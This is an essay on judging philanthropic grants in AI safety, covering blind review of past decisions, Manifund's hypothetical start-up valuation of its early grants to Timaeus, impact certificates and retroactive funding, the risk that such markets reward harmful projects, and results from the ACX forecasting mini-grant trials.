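A funder can judge past grants more fairly by keeping a record of each decision and later having somebody who doesn't know the outcome review it. The record should contain the application, the main reasons for and against funding it, the funding bar at the time, the estimated probabilities of a few outcomes, and a description of what would count as failure. For the video game, a manager might have written that there was a 60% chance of a finished game within 18 months and a 5% chance of more than 100,000 players, and that the project would be in trouble if there was no playable prototype after six months.

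The reviewer should read such records in a mixed batch of hits, failures and rejected applications. If the batch contained only failures, the reviewer would already know the results. For each record, the reviewer would say whether the estimates were sensible, whether the manager had missed an obvious check, and whether the grant met the bar. The funder would reveal the results only after collecting the answers.

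Hiding the result can be impossible, because people in a small field will recognise a famous success like MATS. Removing names would help, but it would also remove much of the evidence, since many small grants are bets on a person. Reviewers from outside the field would recognise fewer grants but might misjudge the research. If a reviewer already knows the result, reading the manager's reasons before judging may still help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators showed less outcome bias when their attention was first drawn to the decision-makers' intentions.

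Reviewers can't forget what the field has learned since the grant, either. Someone who reads the 2022 application today may know that several similar games failed and find it hard to imagine not knowing that. The record should therefore list the comparable projects the manager considered at the time.

Managers may also learn to write for the reviewer. A well-written record can leave out a fact that would have led the fund to reject the application, and a reviewer who sees only the record won't notice. To catch such omissions, the reviewer could spend an hour looking for information that was available when the fund decided. For the video game, the reviewer might ask another developer what a finished game would have cost in 2022.

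Keeping records also takes time. The fund had paid the $100,000 without tying instalments to progress. One manager thought tying them might have been a good idea, but he warned that agreeing on concrete criteria with an applicant could easily double the time an evaluation takes. The extra time seems excessive for a $5,000 travel grant but reasonable for a $100,000 project whose main risk is that nothing will appear. A manager could record a few reasons and probabilities for the fund's own use much faster, because the applicant would not have to agree to them.

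A reader of *Review of Past Grants* suggested spending about 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluator. Assuming a budget of $1 million a year, this would provide $60,000 to review three years of grants, which the evaluator might do in four to six months. The fund actually paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and 2% of that would have been about $243,000. The reader also wanted funders to record, when making each grant, whether it was a long shot.

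Even a reviewer who knows nothing about the results may share the funder's mistaken beliefs. If both think games are a good way to recruit researchers, the reviewer will endorse the decision to fund each game, even if one after another fails. Only the results of many grants can expose this kind of error. If reviewers approve of nearly every decision in a run of twenty failures, the funder should question the reviewers' judgement as well as its own.

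## Should early funders be credited or paid for later success?

Early investors in a successful company make money that they can invest again, but a donor who makes an excellent early grant has less money to give next time. Manifund thinks philanthropy should give such donors more influence, and would eventually like to see them paid. To illustrate the idea, it worked out in 2026 what its first grants to the research group Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up.

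### Timaeus as a start-up

Timaeus began in 2023 as a planned six-month project on how structure develops inside AI models during training. By 2025 it was receiving grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund's calculation has four steps:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
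2. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's grant, its share is $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had spent on regranting since it began.

Manifund considered 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus. It also assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary ownership every year. But it did not account for dilution, which reduces earlier investors' share of a company when it sells new shares. If each of the three later rounds (2024, 2025 and 2026) sold a fifth of the ownership, early donors would keep 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake.

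| Timaeus's share of the $160 million | Return without dilution | Value of the $143,000 | Return with dilution | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1 million | 68 times | $9.8 million |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.6 million | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| 5% | 13 times | $1.9 million | 7 times | $1.0 million |

With dilution, Manifund's own 20% no longer covers its regranting budget. The figure of a fifth sold in each round is also a guess, since charities don't sell shares. A funder that pays for nearly all of an organisation's future work could claim to have bought most of its impact. If the 2026 grant had bought 80% of the ownership, Manifund's $143,000 would be worth only about $244,000, or 1.7 times the original sum.

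Treating all the money from 2023 as a single round is a simplification that works against Manifund, because its regrantors paid before the Survival and Flourishing Fund did, when Timaeus had less to show. In a real start-up, the first investors would probably have paid less for each share.

This method's biggest weakness is that later funding reflects what another funder expects, and Coefficient Giving made its grant largely for work that Resolution had yet to do. By the same method, the two grants from 2025 made the $143,000 worth about $835,000 that year. One funder's later decision raised that value ninefold, whether or not Timaeus's research had improved. The method would also give a score of zero to a two-person group that solved an important problem cheaply and then disbanded.

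Manifund also chose the example after it had succeeded, and thinks it may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. It used the figure to appeal for at least $2 million, and ideally $5 million, for its regrantors, arguing that a few successes can prove the value of a hits-based programme. That is true if the successes are worth more than the whole programme cost, but here that comparison depends on guesses about ownership.

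The calculation does show that four regrantors backed an untested group whose staff later helped to found the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. That is evidence of good judgement and a reason for donors to consider when a fund gave as well as to whom. A fund that first supported Timaeus in 2025 could also list it among its successes after taking much less risk.

### How a later buyer can pay for early work

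Retroactive funding would turn this imaginary return into a real one. It means paying for work once its results are known, and an impact certificate is a way to pass some of the payment to early backers. For a research stipend it would work like this:

1. A researcher who needs $40,000 offers a certificate for the project.
2. An investor pays $40,000 for the certificate, and the researcher does the work.
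3. A foundation looks at the results. If it likes them, it buys the certificate from the investor.
4. If the project fails, nobody buys the certificate and the investor loses the $40,000.

Paul Christiano proposed impact certificates as a way for altruists to trade good deeds. Anyone who does something useful can issue one certificate for the work and sell all or part of that certificate. A buyer should pay what, in hindsight, it would have paid to make the work happen. The people involved must agree how to divide the certificate, so they settle among themselves how to share credit.

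Christiano saw that buyers might pay for things that would have happened anyway. If particle physicists produce some cosmology as a by-product of their research, a cosmology funder who buys the certificates is paying for work it would have had for free. He guessed that this problem mattered less than the many cheap and useful projects that nobody was doing.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2021 that people find it easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be. With Optimism, a company that builds on Ethereum, he proposed a "Results Oracle", a body that commits in advance to rewarding projects that turn out well. Matuschak notes in *Retroactive public goods funding* that the proposal did not settle how the body would pay. Experts could divide a fixed sum, or the body could reward whoever held a token linked to the project.

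Optimism held its first round later that year. According to *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 projects for work already done. Rewards like these mostly help people who can afford to work before they are paid. An engineer who needs a salary for six months also needs an investor to pay it until the reward arrives.

### Why a success has to cost more than the work

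Suppose again that a $40,000 stipend has a 10% chance of a result worth $1 million to the funder. Ten such stipends cost investors $400,000 and produce one success on average. If the foundation only repaid the cost of the successful one, the investors would lose 90% of their money. To break even, they need

$40,000 ÷ 0.10 = $400,000

for each success. That seems a lot for six months of one person's work, but a funder that made the ten grants itself would also spend $400,000 per success, with $360,000 of it going to failures.

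Scott Alexander's rule for later buyers gives the same price. The buyer divides the grant it would have made by the project's chance of success. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* says that a fund that would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well should pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference goes well.

At that price, the funder shifts the risk to investors but pays no less for each success. It saves money only if investors choose better than it does. If they can find researchers with a 20% chance of success, each success costs them $200,000, and any price between $200,000 and $400,000 leaves both sides better off. Investors may also want a return for waiting. At 10% a year for three years, $400,000 becomes about $532,000, though the funder can earn a return on its own money in the meantime.

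The rule is least helpful when the funder and the investor disagree about a project, which is when an outside investor could add the most. Suppose the funder had put the researcher's chance of success at 1%. Dividing $40,000 by 1% gives $4 million, four times what the result is worth. An investor who put the chance at 10% needs $400,000, and the funder should pay no more than $1 million. The rule doesn't set a price within that range, so the investor has to guess it.

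Projects that everyone recognises as good create a different problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, Alexander imagines a project that costs $1 million and will obviously produce $5 million in benefits. Whoever buys the certificate first can sell it for almost $5 million without having contributed any insight. A founder who keeps the certificate instead gets rich, and the charity's donors pay several times the cost of the work.

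Alexander suggests that large foundations might consider one excellent AI safety researcher worth $10 million a year, though that person earns an ordinary six-figure engineer's salary. With a successful impact market, they might have to pay more than ten times as much for the same research. One of his tentative solutions is to have investors compete by accepting smaller stakes. If the winner pays $1 million for 21% of the $5 million project and the founder can't sell the rest, the buyer pays only $1.05 million for that stake. In the 2024 round of his own grants programme, he made direct grants first and offered only the leftover proposals to investors, so he could fund the projects he recognised as good at cost.

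### Investors don't pay for the harm

In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) object that investors may fund a project that everyone expects to do more harm than good. Investors profit from lucky successes, but because a certificate can't be worth less than nothing, they lose no more from a disaster than from a harmless failure.

Alexander illustrates this with a $1 million malaria project that produces $5 million of benefits but has a 25% chance of giving people cancer, at a cost of $100 million. On average, the project does about $20 million of harm. An investor who cares only about money still expects to receive

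0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million

for the $1 million, because nobody can make certificate holders pay for the cancers. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were most worried about fields like AI safety, where a well-meant project can include a dangerous experiment or intensify competition between AI companies.

Denis Drescher, who was trying to set up an impact market, described a remedy he had developed, called "attributed impact", in comments on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*. The buyer estimates both what the project was expected to be worth beforehand and what it achieved, and pays according to the lower figure. The malaria project's expected value was negative, so the buyer pays nothing even if everyone is cured and nobody gets cancer.

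Taken literally, this cap would also discourage investors from funding good projects that are unlikely to succeed. The $40,000 stipend has an ex ante value of $100,000, so a buyer would pay at most that much for a success. With a 10% chance of success, the investor could expect at most $10,000 back. At those odds, a project's ex ante value would have to be at least ten times its cost for investors to break even.

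It would be better for buyers to use the ex ante value as a test, refusing certificates for bets that were expected to be harmful and paying the usual price for the others. Astral Codex Ten took roughly this approach in 2024. The organisers planned to keep projects that risked severe harm off the market, and encouraged buyers to reject any they thought could have caused harm.

Buyers still have to judge afterwards how dangerous a project looked beforehand. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect hindsight bias to make a risky experiment that ended well seem safer than it was. Investors who expect buyers to make that mistake will fund risky experiments. A risk assessment written before the work began would help, but buyers may not read it or may simply pay for results they like.

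As with the unilateralist's curse, one careless buyer is enough to give a harmful project's certificate value. If ten possible buyers each have an independent 5% chance of ignoring the risk, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Critics can't easily push the price down by betting against the certificate. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well, and someone would then pay $1 million for its certificate, the certificate is worth $100,000 today, and anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average.

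Ordinary funders can misjudge a harmful project too, but they are trying to do good and would normally count the harm as a reason to refuse. An investor who only wants a profit can fund the project knowing it is harmful.

The team behind Drescher's Impact Markets project replied that prizes already create the same incentive without routinely causing catastrophes, and that anyone with money and a Twitter following can reward a dangerous project. They doubted that investors would put much money into work that no major buyer had said it wanted. They also ran their marketplace centrally, so they could hide certificates, limit resale or shut it down. These controls answer part of the objection, but only while the people in charge are careful. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought that the people running a market should never be paid retroactively for building it, because they too would profit if it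 went well and lose little if it did harm.

Readers suggested making investors put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project did harm, or buy insurance against the harm. To set the deposit, somebody would have to estimate the danger in advance, which is one of the tasks the market was meant to handle. With insurance, the insurer would have to make that estimate, and a trusted panel would assess the actual harm later. No deposit would be large enough to cover the worst outcomes in AI safety, and possibly nobody would survive to pay an insurance claim.

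The objection is much weaker for projects that can do little harm, such as a free software tool or a course. A funder could test retroactive payments on these projects and keep making ordinary grants for research that might speed up AI progress.

### The forecasting mini-grants

Alexander and Manifund tried the idea in 2023 with small projects on forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, Alexander promised to buy certificates after about six months. He would spend $20,000 or three times what investors had put in, whichever was less, and divide it in proportion to the value of each project. For legal reasons, only people with a high income or more than $1 million in wealth could invest. An anonymous donor then offered another $20,000, to be spent if there were enough good projects.

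Investors paid $33,220 for stakes in 18 projects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*. Five judges valued each project, and Scott Alexander offered the median value. At those prices, only one project made a profit for its investors. Alexander and Austin Chen then decided to pay more for two others they especially liked, which brought the total payout to about $31,000. Investors would have got back 94 cents per dollar if all of it had gone to them, but some founders had kept stakes in their own projects and were due a share.

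The most profitable project was a series of classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. One investor had bought the whole certificate for $300. The teacher expected about ten students and got 60, and the judges valued the classes at $7,500, or 25 times the investment. The investor received all $7,500 because the teacher had kept no share of the certificate. Alexander offered to cover some of the teacher's other expenses.

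Knowing the results didn't make a project's value obvious. Alexander sketched a calculation in which the Maryland classes might produce two people who each did $100,000 of good, and suggested $100,000 as a plausible total. He then discounted that figure heavily, partly because teaching rationality had little to do with forecasting. Another project, an impact market for journalism in India, was still unfinished. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the judges, recommended paying $50,000 for it, more than twice what any other judge assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median was $1,000. Alexander felt they had failed the founder because the judges had ended up predicting the future. He offered to wait and pay up to $10,000 if the project eventually succeeded.

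Investors also chose differently from the judges. Their largest investment, about $8,000, subsidised betting on an existing prediction market, and the judges struggled to see why this was useful. Nobody invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a news-style website for forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. In an ordinary grant round, he could have asked for only what the site cost to build.

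Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. Chen, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, might have given it 6. The trial showed that people could run such a market without anyone feeling cheated, but not that investors were better at choosing projects. It was also a poor imitation of the market its supporters had in mind, because it had one main buyer, a fixed pot of money and a six-month deadline.

### A larger round

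The next round, in 2024, had more potential buyers. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other funds agreed to consider buying certificates, and certificates would also be considered in the next round of Alexander's own grants. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* let each funder decide how to value a project, which respected the funders' judgement but left investors unsure how much they would earn if a project succeeded.

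Alexander had turned down 317 of 351 proposals. Only 44 were listed when Astral Codex Ten announced the market, although about 140 had founders who were interested and eligible. Anyone could invest this time, but Manifund would pay profits only as credit to donate to other charities. This made the round legally simpler but removed the usual reason for investing. Alexander warned that the buyers might lose interest or run short of money, and one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, is now closing.

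One of the 44 was a plan to give *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to students in Bangalore. Alexander had rejected it because an earlier attempt had made people angry about spending charitable money on fan fiction. He thought that if an investor paid for the plan and evidence later showed that the books had done good, he might buy the certificate without looking crazy. Retroactive funding could help because the investor would risk their reputation first. But Alexander would still need to find out whether the book had changed readers' plans. That is as difficult after the event as it was for the olympiad prizes.

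### Comparing funders with pretend money

In 2026 Chen admitted that small trials had not proved the case for impact markets as he had hoped. He had proposed a session on their future at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. He still considered the markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, but thought they were too complicated for small sums because people who can think like early investors are scarce and organising all the parties is expensive.

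The 2023 round illustrates how expensive judging can be. If each of the five judges had spent half an hour on each of the 18 projects, they would have worked 45 hours. At $100 an hour, that would have cost $4,500, or 14% of the payout, not counting the investors' time or the software.

Chen now suggests that founders set up ordinary companies where they can. Charitable funders could then buy real shares, and a large foundation could reward good work with a prize or buy out the early investors. Company law already has rules for dividing ownership. But shares wouldn't determine how much a safety result is worth, and a company with no paying customers would still depend on a foundation to reward it.

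Much AI safety work happens in nonprofits such as MATS and Resolution, so Manifund also plans to demonstrate impact markets with pretend money, as it did for Timaeus. Chen wants to publish spreadsheets that estimate the value of past grants, much as GiveWell did in its early years, but mainly to compare funds. Donors could then see which of Longview, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient Giving had used its money best.

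Donors have few such comparisons for AI safety, but scores based on later funding would favour some kinds of grant over others. A stipend that helps an engineer get a job at an AI company doesn't lead to a later grant, and neither does a policy project that achieves its aim and ends. Coefficient Giving's decisions would also determine many of the scores, so small funds could improve theirs by guessing what it will support next. Coefficient Giving itself would be hard to score this way, because often no larger funder comes after it.

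Manifund could make the comparison fairer by starting with every grant each fund made in a given year, including those whose recipients never raised money again. It could show the returns under several assumed ownership shares, as in the table for Timaeus, and add separate estimates for careers and finished projects. If one fund did better under most of these assumptions, that would give donors a much better reason to trust it than a 53-fold return on its best grant would.
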